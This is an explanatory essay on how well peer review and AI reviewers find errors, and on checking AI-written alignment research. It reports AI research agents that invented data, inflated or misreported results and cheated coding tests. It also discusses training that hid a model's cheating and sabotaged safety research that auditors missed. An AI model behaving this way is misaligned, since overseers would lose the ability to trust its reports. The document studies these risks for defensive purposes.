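Kirgis and colleagues say that grading takes experts days, which is why they could study only two papers. The judges had also spent months on the questions beforehand. Shadow evaluations are a good way to test an AI system, but they can't be used to vet its work on a new question, because nobody has done that research yet.

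The judges' knowledge can also bias them. They knew that an AI system had written the papers and, unlike ordinary referees, they had their own answers to the same questions. Africa wrote in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave the comment out of a real review.

Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews, and many of the criticisms are specific enough for others to check. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. But the study included no good AI-written paper, so it can't show whether these judges would have recognised one.

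Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' logs and code, so they could check things that a reader of the finished papers could not. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the results look better. In five cases a subsidiary agent had invented or misreported results, but the main agent noticed each time and kept those results out of the final paper.

### What the text of a paper can't show

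Some flaws leave no trace in a paper's text. One is data leakage, in which information from the test data influences how a model is built. Suppose a paper says that the researchers trained a model on 20,000 examples and tested it on 10,000, and the code contains these lines:

```
train = data[0:20000]
test  = data[15000:25000]
```

The sentence in the paper is accurate, but 5,000 of the test examples were also in the training data. If the model has memorised those and gets 70% of the others right, it will score 85%. The paper would contain the same sentence if the training and test sets did not overlap, so even a very careful referee could not detect the overlap.

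Selective reporting is equally hard to see. Suppose a system tries 20 methods, each truly 70% accurate, on a test of 1,000 questions. If the methods make independent mistakes, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average, by chance. If the paper presents only that method and the other 19 attempts appear only in the logs, readers will see a correctly reported score that makes the method look better than it is.

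Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such problems in two systems, Agent Laboratory and the version of the AI Scientist that produced the workshop paper. They invented a task in which a program learns a hidden rule for sorting sequences of coloured shapes. The underlying models could not have seen this task in training.

In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist still reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. It had used only part of the data it was given, or made up new data, which its papers did not always mention. It had not trained on the test data. Luo and colleagues could recognise the scores as impossible because they had corrupted the labels themselves, but an ordinary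 referee would not have known that the labels were wrong.

Another experiment tested how the systems choose which results to pursue or report. Researchers are supposed to choose between methods using validation data, which they keep separate from the final test data. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and swapped their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist never chose this experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory chose it 1% of the time before the swap and 10% afterwards. Both systems therefore tend to favour experiments with high test scores, which inflates the scores in their papers.

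### How much the research record helps

Luo and colleagues then measured how much easier these flaws are to detect with the logs and code. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which contained it. They gave a language model, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code, and asked whether the flaw was present. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

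| Flaw | Correct answers, paper alone | Correct answers, with logs and code | Detection rate, paper alone | Detection rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing favourable datasets for the test | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Misleading choice of performance measure | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% |
| Selective reporting of results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% |
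| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% |

The model did little better than guessing when it had only the paper. The record helped most with data leakage, where the decisive evidence is in the code, and least with the choice of datasets, which a reader can partly judge from the paper.

With the record, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, compared with 44% when it saw only the paper. If one paper in ten contained a particular flaw, fewer than a quarter of the model's warnings with the record would be correct. The check would still be useful, because about 3.3% of the papers it passed would have the flaw, compared with 9.6% if the model had seen only the paper.

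The exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The model checked for one named flaw at a time, which is easier than checking for any flaw. Luo and colleagues also created some of the flaws themselves, because the two systems rarely or never produced them. To create data leakage, for instance, they changed the code to include the test data in the training data, and they edited the logs to match. Flaws that arise naturally may be harder to spot. But newer models would probably do better than the one they used.

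The main comparison is more reliable than the individual rates, because the model checked the same projects for the same flaws in both conditions. It does not show whether the logs or the code helped more, since the model received them together. It also does not show how much the record would help human reviewers. The FARS reviewers had a record, but no comparison group reviewed the same papers without it.

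Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code for all AI-generated research. This works only if the record is trustworthy. Tang and colleagues point out that if an agent both runs the experiments and reports on them, its departures from the plan are hard to detect afterwards. In FARS, a separate program assigns the experiments one at a time, tracks progress and checks that the outputs are complete. A journal could go further and ask for logs that the agent cannot edit.

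The record can also be too long for a person to read. FARS averaged about 130 million tokens (words or parts of words) per paper, although much of this was probably the same text processed repeatedly. A human auditor can trace the main result through the code and logs, but will usually need software to search the rest for experiments that the paper leaves out.

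## AI reviewers compared with human referees

Language models can read a manuscript together with its code and supplementary files, which few referees have time to do. Judges who compare AI-written reviews with human ones often rate the AI reviews favorably, but results are much more mixed when researchers plant errors and count how many the AI reviewers find.

### Scientists rate 2,960 criticisms

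Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. They compared the referees' reports with reviews by three AI models from late 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models received each manuscript as it stood before peer review, with any figures, code and supplementary files. They could search the web except for the publisher's site, which might have contained the referees' reports.

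The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms, and 45 scientists who knew the relevant subfields spent 469 hours rating them. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Each scientist also chose the best and worst of a paper's human referees.

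| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated referee | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated referee | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 scored 11.6 percentage points higher than the top-rated referee on the combined measure, across the papers where both could be compared (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 20.3). The smaller leads of the other two models could easily be due to chance. All three models were wrong more often than the top-rated referee.

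The combined measure describes the average quality of a criticism, not how many good criticisms a review contains. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while the referees could write as many as they liked. This limit may have raised the AI reviewers' average by making them choose their strongest points, although the researchers consider it a handicap. Judging by the published counts, the top-rated referee made about 5.0 criticisms meeting all three standards per paper, compared with 2.4 for GPT-5.2. An author who wanted to fix as many problems as possible would probably have learned more from that referee.

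The ratings are also less certain than they look. Two scientists independently rated 27 of the papers and agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time. Because most criticisms were correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. The scientists seem to have known which reviews came from AI models, since a survey asked them to compare the AI reviewers with the referees.

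Their most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that a model did not know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis, but physicists at CERN normally keep those details within their collaboration. In other cases, a model reported that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality study had ignored a known bias, although the paper contained an equation to correct it.

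The models were better at laborious checks, especially of statistics and code. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's equations with its code and pointed out that readers could not tell which version of the method the researchers had used. This criticism impressed the scientist who rated it, who does not regularly read code because it takes too long.

### Why overlap matters

An extra reviewer is useful only if they notice something the others missed, so three reviewers who always notice the same things will find no more errors than one would alone.

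Kim and colleagues measured how much reviews of the same paper overlap by pairing every criticism in one review with every criticism in another. A pair matched if both criticisms made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. For two AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs matched, compared with 3% for two human referees.

The sevenfold gap somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the AI reviews were about half as long. If two four-point reviews share two points, 2 of the 16 pairs of points match (12.5%). If two eight-point reviews share four points, the overlap is still half, but only 4 of the 64 pairs match (6.3%). After adjusting for average length, an AI reviewer's criticism had roughly three times as many matches in another AI review as a referee's criticism had in another referee's report.

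AI reviewers' criticisms overlap, which limits the value of adding more of them. One AI reviewer made 27% of the criticisms that a human referee had made, about as many as a second human referee did (26%). Three AI reviewers together made 46%, whereas three reviewers who each had a 27% chance of making a given criticism, independently of the others, would have made 61%. Some of that shortfall would occur with any reviewers, because some problems are easier to notice than others.

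Litvak found a similar pattern with his 100 planted errors. The best of the 11 systems caught 71, and together they caught 93. If the systems had missed errors independently, they would together have missed fewer than one in 1,000 instead of seven in 100. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

Overlap among AI reviewers also makes their agreement less convincing. If three of them object to a normal practice at CERN because all three lack information about it, an editor may mistake their shared error for independent confirmation of a problem.

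An AI reviewer can still make correct criticisms that a group of human referees doesn't make. About 26% of the AI criticisms in Kim's study matched nothing the referees had written, and 82% of those were correct. They were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than criticisms the referees had also made.

### AI reviews against paid expert reviews

King and Worthington (2026) draw a stronger conclusion in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 papers submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before authors send them to a journal. The service asks reviewers to read the whole paper and give comprehensive, constructive advice. It had collected 134 reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated their review high or very high in quality.

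Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers under two conditions. In one, it had the manuscript and the instructions given to the human reviewers, but no tools. In the other, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared the AI and human reviews without being told which was which. Former journal editors judged a sample of the pairs.

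The AI reviews scored much better than the human reviews on every measure. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews did. Writing style can sway the scores AI models give, so King and Worthington also tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style.

These results do not show what share of a paper's errors the AI reviewers or the human referees found. The papers were ordinary drafts without planted errors, and each comparison set one review against another. For the overall ranking, the AI judge was given only the two reviews, so it could not detect a fatal flaw that both had missed.

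The finding about incorrect claims seems to contradict Kim's study, in which AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best referees. Claude Opus 4.8 is a newer model, which may explain part of the difference. The studies also judged claims by different standards. King and Worthington checked claims against the manuscript, which can expose a misreading but not a criticism that ignores what is normal in the field, while Kim's scientists could recognise both.

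An AI judge may also be too generous. Kim and colleagues built an automatic version of their test, in which a model judged that 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards. The scientists judged that 60.0% did. The two figures cover slightly different sets of papers, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The former editors' judgements are therefore important support for King and Worthington's conclusion.

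Other comparisons have had conflicting results. King and Worthington describe a comparison covering 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which the human referees made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know who had written each review, rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

### Tests with known errors

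For FLAWS, Xi and colleagues planted one error in each of 713 versions of recent machine-learning papers and asked five models to find it. A model could list up to ten suspicious passages in order of importance. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did best. The error was in its list in 39.1% of cases, in its top three passages in 19.2%, and in its first choice in 9.0%. A reader who checked ten passages in each of 100 papers would therefore read 1,000 passages to find about 39 errors.

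These errors were unusually hard to detect. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and the researchers discarded any error that the same model rated too easy or could find. They kept only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's. The 39.1% detection rate is therefore probably lower than the rate for a typical error that invalidates a claim.

Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted more than ten errors in each paper in *PaperAudit-Bench*. GPT-5 found 51.4% of them when it read each paper once. The models were generally worse at finding exaggerated claims than contradictions or faulty logic, and errors in abstracts were the hardest to find. Human referees also tend to miss overstated abstracts, so AI reviewers may share one of human referees' main weaknesses.

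The models found more errors when they could report more findings. In a test on single sections with about one planted error each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 82.0% of the errors when it could report any number of findings, but only 20.5% of its findings matched a planted error. When it could report only one finding, it found 45.8% of the errors, and 51.0% of its findings matched. Some of the findings that didn't match may have been real flaws in the original papers.

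Tu and colleagues also asked GPT-5 for ordinary reviews. It gave the original papers an average score of 7.27 out of 10 and the altered versions 6.63 or 6.41, depending on which model had planted the errors. An editor who saw only a score of 6.5 would have little reason to suspect that the paper had more than ten errors. By comparison, 76% of the untrained reviewers in the BMJ trial recommended rejecting the second test paper, although its errors may have been more serious.

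Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, studied the reasoning that connects results to conclusions. They used a language model to alter nearly 150 AI papers, for instance by turning a correlation into a causal claim or adding an improvement that the experiments had not measured. They compared AI reviews of the original and altered versions.

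A reviewer who noticed the faults should have written more about soundness, made fewer positive comments and given a lower score. Dycke and Gurevych found no significant effect of the faults on the reviews. Their method measures average changes, so a model could have mentioned some of the faults without changing the averages. But an editor who relied on the tone or the score would have had no warning.

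### Newer models

Later tests include some much higher scores:

| Errors | Published | Best AI reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAWS | November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39.1% with ten guesses |
| PaperAudit-Bench | January 2026 | GPT-5 | 51.4% in one reading |
| 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's altered papers | June 2026 | ProReviewer | 27% |
| Litvak's psychology papers | November 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
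| Zubeldia's astrophysics papers | November 2026 | Skepthical | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia's machine-learning papers | November 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% |

The studies tested different errors, so their scores do not measure progress from one model to the next. Zubeldia and colleagues included blatant errors and typos, while Xi and colleagues removed the easy ones. The low score on faulty reasoning comes from *ProReviewer* and is for a system built on a small model. The best competing system found 21% of these errors.

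Newer models did not consistently do better in tests on the same errors. On Litvak's papers, GPT-5.5 found 71 errors when set to reason at length, compared with 56 for GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.8 found 52, compared with 59 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In Kim's automatic test, GPT-5.2 made 32% of the referees' best criticisms and the newer GPT-5.4 made 27%. GPT-5.4 reached 42% when it could make 15 criticisms instead of five, so raising the limit made more difference than switching between these two models.

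Detection rates can vary widely between models, however. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence request for a referee report on each astrophysics paper. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% and Claude's to 53.3%, but GPT-5.5's only to 61.3%. Two small models trained for reviewing found less than 3%.

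In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, asking the older Pixtral-Large model to verify a paper's content also raised its detection rate, from 14% to 25% in one condition and from 18% to 25% in another.

Zubeldia and colleagues developed Skepthical, which checks a paper's mathematics, numbers and citations separately. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics because it had to retrieve and read the cited papers, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10% on unaltered papers, although AI models made many of the judgements behind those rates.

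These detection rates are mostly higher than the roughly 30% for referees in the BMJ trial, but the studies used different errors and papers. Xi, Tu and Litvak tested only AI systems on their altered papers, so their results cannot show whether human experts would have found more errors.

### People working with AI reviewers

Conferences have begun to combine human and AI review. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised trial of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which an AI system prompted reviewers to make their comments more specific and useful. Specific comments should help authors respond, but they can still be wrong, and a clearer review may not find more of a paper's errors than a vague one.

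For its 2026 conference, AAAI added a clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. In surveys, authors and committee members found the AI reviews useful and preferred them to human reviews in some respects, including technical accuracy. These opinions don't show whether the AI reviews led human reviewers to find more errors, accept false criticisms or read less carefully.

Experiments and records from code review suggest that AI could help or hinder human referees. Developers found far more security flaws when researchers told them to look for them, and an AI criticism that points to a particular passage might similarly help a referee. But at the software company that came to rely on AI review, people commented on a smaller share of code changes than before, although their heavier workload may also have contributed.

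The order of work could matter too. Suppose a referee would find 30% of a paper's errors alone and an AI reviewer would find 60%. If they work independently, the two will find 72% between them. If the referee only checks the AI reviewer's list, the two will find at most 60%, and fewer if the referee rejects some correct criticisms. An editor could preserve the referee's contribution by asking for their report before showing them the AI review.

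Somebody still has to reject the AI reviewer's false criticisms. At GPT-5.2's rate in Kim's study, about one in seven criticisms would be incorrect or unclear, and recognising these often requires knowing the field or having read the whole paper. Authors may not reject them reliably, since they often comply with referees' requests even when the changes make a paper worse.

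## What the record implies for vetting AI-produced safety research

AI developers plan to have AI systems do more and more of the research on AI safety, including alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People will then have to decide which results to rely on when they release a more capable system. They could make serious mistakes if AI systems produce more safety research than anyone can read closely, its flaws include kinds that people usually miss, and real-world evidence about its claims arrives late.

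Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, defend all three premises in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They fear that a developer could release a dangerous system by relying on research that had passed extensive human checks. They assume that the AI systems doing the research have no hidden aims, so their argument does not depend on sabotage.

### Is checking research easier than doing it?

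Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, is more optimistic. In an essay reproduced by Longterm Wiki, he gives five reasons. One is that people only need to align a system that can make more progress on alignment than they can, rather than solve every alignment problem themselves. Another is that evaluation is easier than generation, so people may be able to judge research that they could not have produced. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike accepts that evaluation is not easier for every task. Encrypting a message, for instance, is much easier than breaking the encryption. But he claims evaluation is easier for academic research, including alignment research.

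Checking work can be harder than producing it, and computer science has a well-known example. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no general method can tell for every program whether it will stop. The usual reply is that a customer can reject any program that won't obviously stop. A developer could similarly reject any safety paper that its staff can't follow, much as one journal editor would have rejected an OpenAI manuscript he found unintelligible. This would lose some correct results and still let through papers that seem clear but are wrong, like the one containing Voevodsky's false lemma.

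A better argument for Leike's view is that confirming a flaw is usually much easier than finding it. An expert may need weeks to discover a security hole that a colleague can confirm in minutes. AI systems could search for flaws and leave people to check their reports. However, this helps only with flaws that some system reports. A decision to release an AI system depends on there being no serious flaw left, and checking the reported flaws in a paper cannot show that it has no others.

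Reviewing may also look easier than it is because nobody expects referees to catch everything. The quick reviews in the BMJ trial missed most of the major errors, while the teams that found coding errors in economics and political science studies spent weeks on each article. Weeks of checking is probably still less work than the original research, so Leike's claim may well be right, but that doesn't mean a quick check is enough.

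### Reviewing 1,000 papers

Suppose AI systems write 1,000 safety papers, 100 of them are seriously flawed, and each human reviewer catches 30% of the flawed ones, as in the earlier example with one reviewer. If three reviewers read every paper and their chances of catching a flawed one are independent, all three will miss it 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so about 34 flawed papers will get through.

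But some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching the flaw in half of the papers and no chance in the other half. The average detection rate is still 30%, but three reviewers will now miss about 53 of 100 flawed papers, including all 50 in the undetectable half and about three of the others.

| Reviewers per paper | Total reviewing time | Papers missed if every flaw is equally visible | Papers missed if half the flaws are invisible |
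|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 hours | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 5,425 hours | 34 | 53 |
| 10 | 18,083 hours | 3 | 50 |

The times assume 108.5 minutes per review, which *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports as the average for untrained reviewers in the BMJ trial. Extra reviewers are worth adding if every flaw is equally visible. If half the flaws are invisible, going from three reviewers to ten adds more than 12,000 hours of reviewing and catches only three more flawed papers.

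Comparing the reviewers' lists would not expose the invisible flaws. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. A developer could estimate the number of flawed papers the same way, from the overlap between two reviewers' lists. Suppose 100 papers are flawed and each reviewer finds 30 of them. If all the flaws are equally visible, about nine papers will be on both lists, and the estimate will be correct (30 × 30 / 9 = 100). If half are invisible, about 18 will be on both lists, and the estimate will be only 50. The developer would then conclude that each reviewer catches 60% of the flawed papers, when the true rate is 30%.

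Three ordinary reviews of each of the 1,000 papers would take about 5,400 hours, or roughly three person-years, which a large AI company could easily afford. Thorough checks of all 1,000 at the Institute for Replication's pace would take about 59 person-years. Volume is therefore a much bigger obstacle to the kind of check that can find errors in code than to ordinary refereeing.

Most papers will not affect any important decision, so people could concentrate on the few that do. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if an AI system chooses those papers, people have to trust its judgement about what matters. They suggest asking an AI system to write a few new papers that summarise a large body of research. Developers could score the new papers by how well another system can use them to predict the original conclusions. This would give people much less to read, but a summary that faithfully repeated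 a wrong conclusion would also score well.

A developer could also choose 50 of the 1,000 papers at random and audit them thoroughly, which would take about three years of one person's time. On average, the sample would include five flawed papers. The audit could give a rough idea of how far to trust the other 950, but it couldn't identify which were flawed.

### Why AI-written errors may be harder to see

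People miss many errors in papers by other people, so it would be surprising if they caught nearly all the errors in papers by AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people will do worse on AI-written papers than on human ones. One reason is that AI systems make mistakes that a human colleague would not, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an AI system testing whether a model behaves deceptively might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested.

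Training is another reason, because developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which rewards work that looks right to human judges. A reader commenting on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post about one of Leike's essays, objected that if people select the alignment strategies that look promising to a reviewer, they also select strategies that fool the reviewer. Another reader thought it was very unclear how big this problem would be.

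Its size depends on what happens to the errors that reviewers catch. Take the 1,000 papers in which half of the 100 flaws are invisible. Suppose that developers train the system on the reviewers' verdicts, and that 40 of the 50 visible flaws disappear from the next 1,000 papers. The system may have stopped making those mistakes, or it may now make them in ways that reviewers can't see:

| | Visible flaws | Invisible flaws | Flawed papers missed by three reviewers |
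|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 53 |
| After training, if 40 flaws are gone | 10 | 50 | 51 |
| After training, if 40 flaws have become invisible | 10 | 90 | 91 |

After training, three reviewers would find about nine flawed papers in either case. A developer that saw rejections fall from 47 to nine could not tell whether the research had improved or only become more convincing.

In at least one experiment, training hid a model's cheating without removing it. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* cites this work by Baker and colleagues, who trained the model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The experiment did not study research papers, so it shows that the worst case in the table is possible, but not how likely it is.

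Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors by current AI systems are fairly easy to catch. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. A program can expose such a claim by running the code, but the danger is that AI systems will take similar shortcuts in work that no program can check. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a 2026 post, adds that people are already not very good at catching errors in models' work, and that early successes could make them complacent.

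AI reviewers might catch some errors that people miss. But their criticisms overlap with each other much more than human referees' do, and a reviewer built on the same model as the AI that did the research may miss the same errors.

### Ten sound papers can share one mistake

Referees judge each paper separately, but a decision to release an AI system depends on many papers together. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the combined conclusion can be wrong even if every paper is sound. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave.

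A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer initially sees a 50% chance that the system is dangerous, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If the ten papers are independent, the odds that the system is safe rise to 1,024 to 1, so the risk falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The risk is then about 10% (20% of 50%, plus a small remainder), or roughly 100 times as high.

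A referee who checked each paper perfectly would find no error, because each paper could state openly that it relied on the theory. The mistake is treating the ten papers as independent evidence. Human research has this problem too, but AI systems that share training are likely to make it worse, since they may all favour the same theory. Engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) sometimes map the connections between pieces of evidence, which helps with the connections they know about.

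### When events correct mistakes

In many fields, later work exposes the errors that referees miss. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but they gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI system would do serious harm by giving it a real opportunity. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how well the results apply to the powerful system. If they judge wrongly, the first clear evidence of the mistake could come after the system's release.

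Carlsmith similarly argues that a developer can try again if a mistake ruins an attempt to train a more capable model, but may get no second chance if a mistake in a safety case leads to a catastrophe. A reader went further in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*. The reader argued that alignment research may be inherently harder to automate, however much effort people put into it, because it depends on fallible human judgement, while research on making AI more capable can ultimately be judged by objective results such as revenue.

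A good deal of safety research is already tested in practice. Current AI systems often misbehave in small ways, and researchers can study these failures and try to correct them. For example, they can check whether a method for reducing cheating on coding tasks works on the next model. But nobody knows whether the lessons will still apply to systems more capable than people. Jan Leike told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

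Slow correction also happens outside AI safety, as Heartbleed and the suspect clinical trials showed. In those cases the harm was serious but limited, and people could still repair the code or retract the trials. The argument about late testing is strongest for claims about systems that could cause irreversible harm, and it is weak for most day-to-day safety research.

### Research with a measurable target

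How much people have to check also depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith thinks automation will be easiest where a number measures success. For example, alignment researchers can measure how often a model cheats or flatters its users and try to reduce the rate. According to Bowkis and colleagues, AI agents already work on such metrics in research by Wen and colleagues (2026).

The metric "performance gap recovered" measures how well a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 90% if it learned from correct answers. If it learns from the weak supervisor's answers instead and reaches 81%, it has recovered 21 of the 30 percentage points, or 70% of the gap. This setup roughly imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

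A developer could check 1,000 results of this kind without anyone reading the papers, by running each method on questions the AI researcher had never seen, so volume would be much less of a problem. This test would catch invented scores and would usually reveal scores inflated by data leakage or by choosing the best of many attempts.

People would still have to decide whether the number measures something important. For example, a method may work well when a small model supervises a larger one but fail when people supervise a system much more capable than themselves. Making this judgment once per metric instead of once per paper saves a great deal of work, but a flawed metric can distort the conclusions of every paper that uses it. Bowkis and colleagues expect this risk to grow when AI systems start designing the metrics as well.

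### Experiments and arguments without a score

Much alignment research has no single score to judge it by but still produces data. For example, researchers might train a model on insecure code, notice that it misbehaves in unrelated ways, and test different explanations. Carlsmith compares this to biology or physics and is fairly optimistic about automating it, because people have a good record of judging such work. Experiments on AI models are also quick, and researchers can examine a model's internal workings much more easily than a brain's.

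However, around half of the published results that the replication projects tested did not replicate. Scientists have a good record of finding errors over decades of repeated experiments, but a much weaker one when they have only a new paper to read. If AI systems can repeat and extend experiments quickly, they could help find those errors sooner. But a developer that acts on each paper as soon as it appears will get only the reliability of peer review.

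Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include identifying new ways AI could become dangerous and deciding whether the evidence in a safety case, taken together, shows that the risk is acceptable. Philosophers and political thinkers have relied largely on the same methods for centuries and still disagree about many basic questions. Proof assistants offer limited help because they can check a theorem about a simplified AI system but not whether a real system resembles it.

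Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of judging the rest. For instance, researchers could have one AI system argue for a correct answer and another for a wrong one, then see whether a person who doesn't know the subject picks the right side. They could run thousands of such experiments to learn which forms of debate help. He also points out that the AI systems need only match the best human researchers at this stage, so people don't yet need a way to judge superhuman work.

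The plan depends on the results carrying over from questions with known answers to questions without them. Carlsmith recognises this difficulty and suggests starting with narrow philosophical questions where experts mostly agree on how good an argument is. That would be useful evidence, but experts may disagree on the questions that matter most for a safety case.

### Testing the result instead of reading the research

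Geoffrey Irving and colleagues argue in *Automation collapse* that testing the AI systems the research produces, instead of checking the papers, saves people less work than it seems to. If an AI system invents a new training method and people judge it only by how the resulting models behave in tests, good behaviour is evidence of safety only if the tests would have exposed an unsafe model. People need an argument that the tests would have done so, and they would need much the same argument if they had designed the method themselves.

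The "collapse" in the title means that a plan that seems to hand the safety problem to AI turns into an ordinary plan that people design, with AI filling in the details. Such a plan can fail in familiar ways. The people who judge the tests may make systematic mistakes that AI systems learn to exploit. An AI reviewer may also detect that an argument is wrong but be unable to show people where.

People can avoid the collapse by examining the AI system's own explanation of why the method is safe, but this means refereeing difficult arguments, which has all the weaknesses described above. Irving and colleagues still think automation could speed up the work enormously. They advise developers to write down in advance why they expect to catch an unsafe result, and to ask whether a simpler scheme with less automation would do, because people could analyse it more easily.

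False alarms are a problem here too. An AI system that searches for misbehaviour may find an unusual phrasing that makes a mostly safe model do something bad. To decide whether this matters, people would have to know how the system found the phrasing and how likely anyone is to use it, so they would need the research record as well as the result.

One reader of the essay noted that the argument people need may sometimes be trivial, which is a fair point about narrow claims. If a method is supposed to improve performance on a certain kind of question, new questions of that kind are clearly a good test. The argument is much harder to make for a claim that a model will behave well in situations unlike any that people have tested, and more tests of the same kind add little evidence.

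### Honest error and deliberate corruption

A checking process that catches honest mistakes may fail against someone who wants to deceive the checker. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager whose code review catches an employee's accidental bugs but not bugs the employee is trying to hide. The manager can still rely on the review if they have good evidence that the employee is honest. Referees usually assume that authors are honest, but it is less clear when they can assume the same of an AI system.

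In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors did not do significantly better than chance at telling deliberately corrupted research from honest research. The 30% detection rate used above comes from errors that nobody designed to escape notice, so it should not be applied to deliberately corrupted work.

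### Measuring how well people check safety research

The detection rate in the example of 1,000 papers comes from medical referees, and reviewers of safety research may do better or worse. Researchers could measure this by planting errors, as the BMJ did. Carlsmith suggests writing subtly bad philosophical arguments, finding people who can't see what is wrong with them, and testing whether AI help improves their judgement. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI to look for them.

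They also suggest using questions that experts can judge but other people can't. The experts' answers would show which papers were flawed, and researchers could then measure how much different kinds of help improve non-experts' judgments. Finished research that an AI system has not seen in training could serve the same purpose, because the correct result is already known.

A developer could run a simpler version by adding 40 papers to its reviewers' normal workload, 20 with known flaws and 20 that experts had checked thoroughly and found sound. If the reviewers caught none of the flaws, their true detection rate for flaws of that kind would almost certainly be below about 17% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The sound papers would show how often reviewers raised false alarms. The trial would have to include flaws in reasoning as well as in code and statistics, because reviewers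 may be much better at finding some kinds than others. Even then, it could include only flaws that somebody already knows how to recognise.
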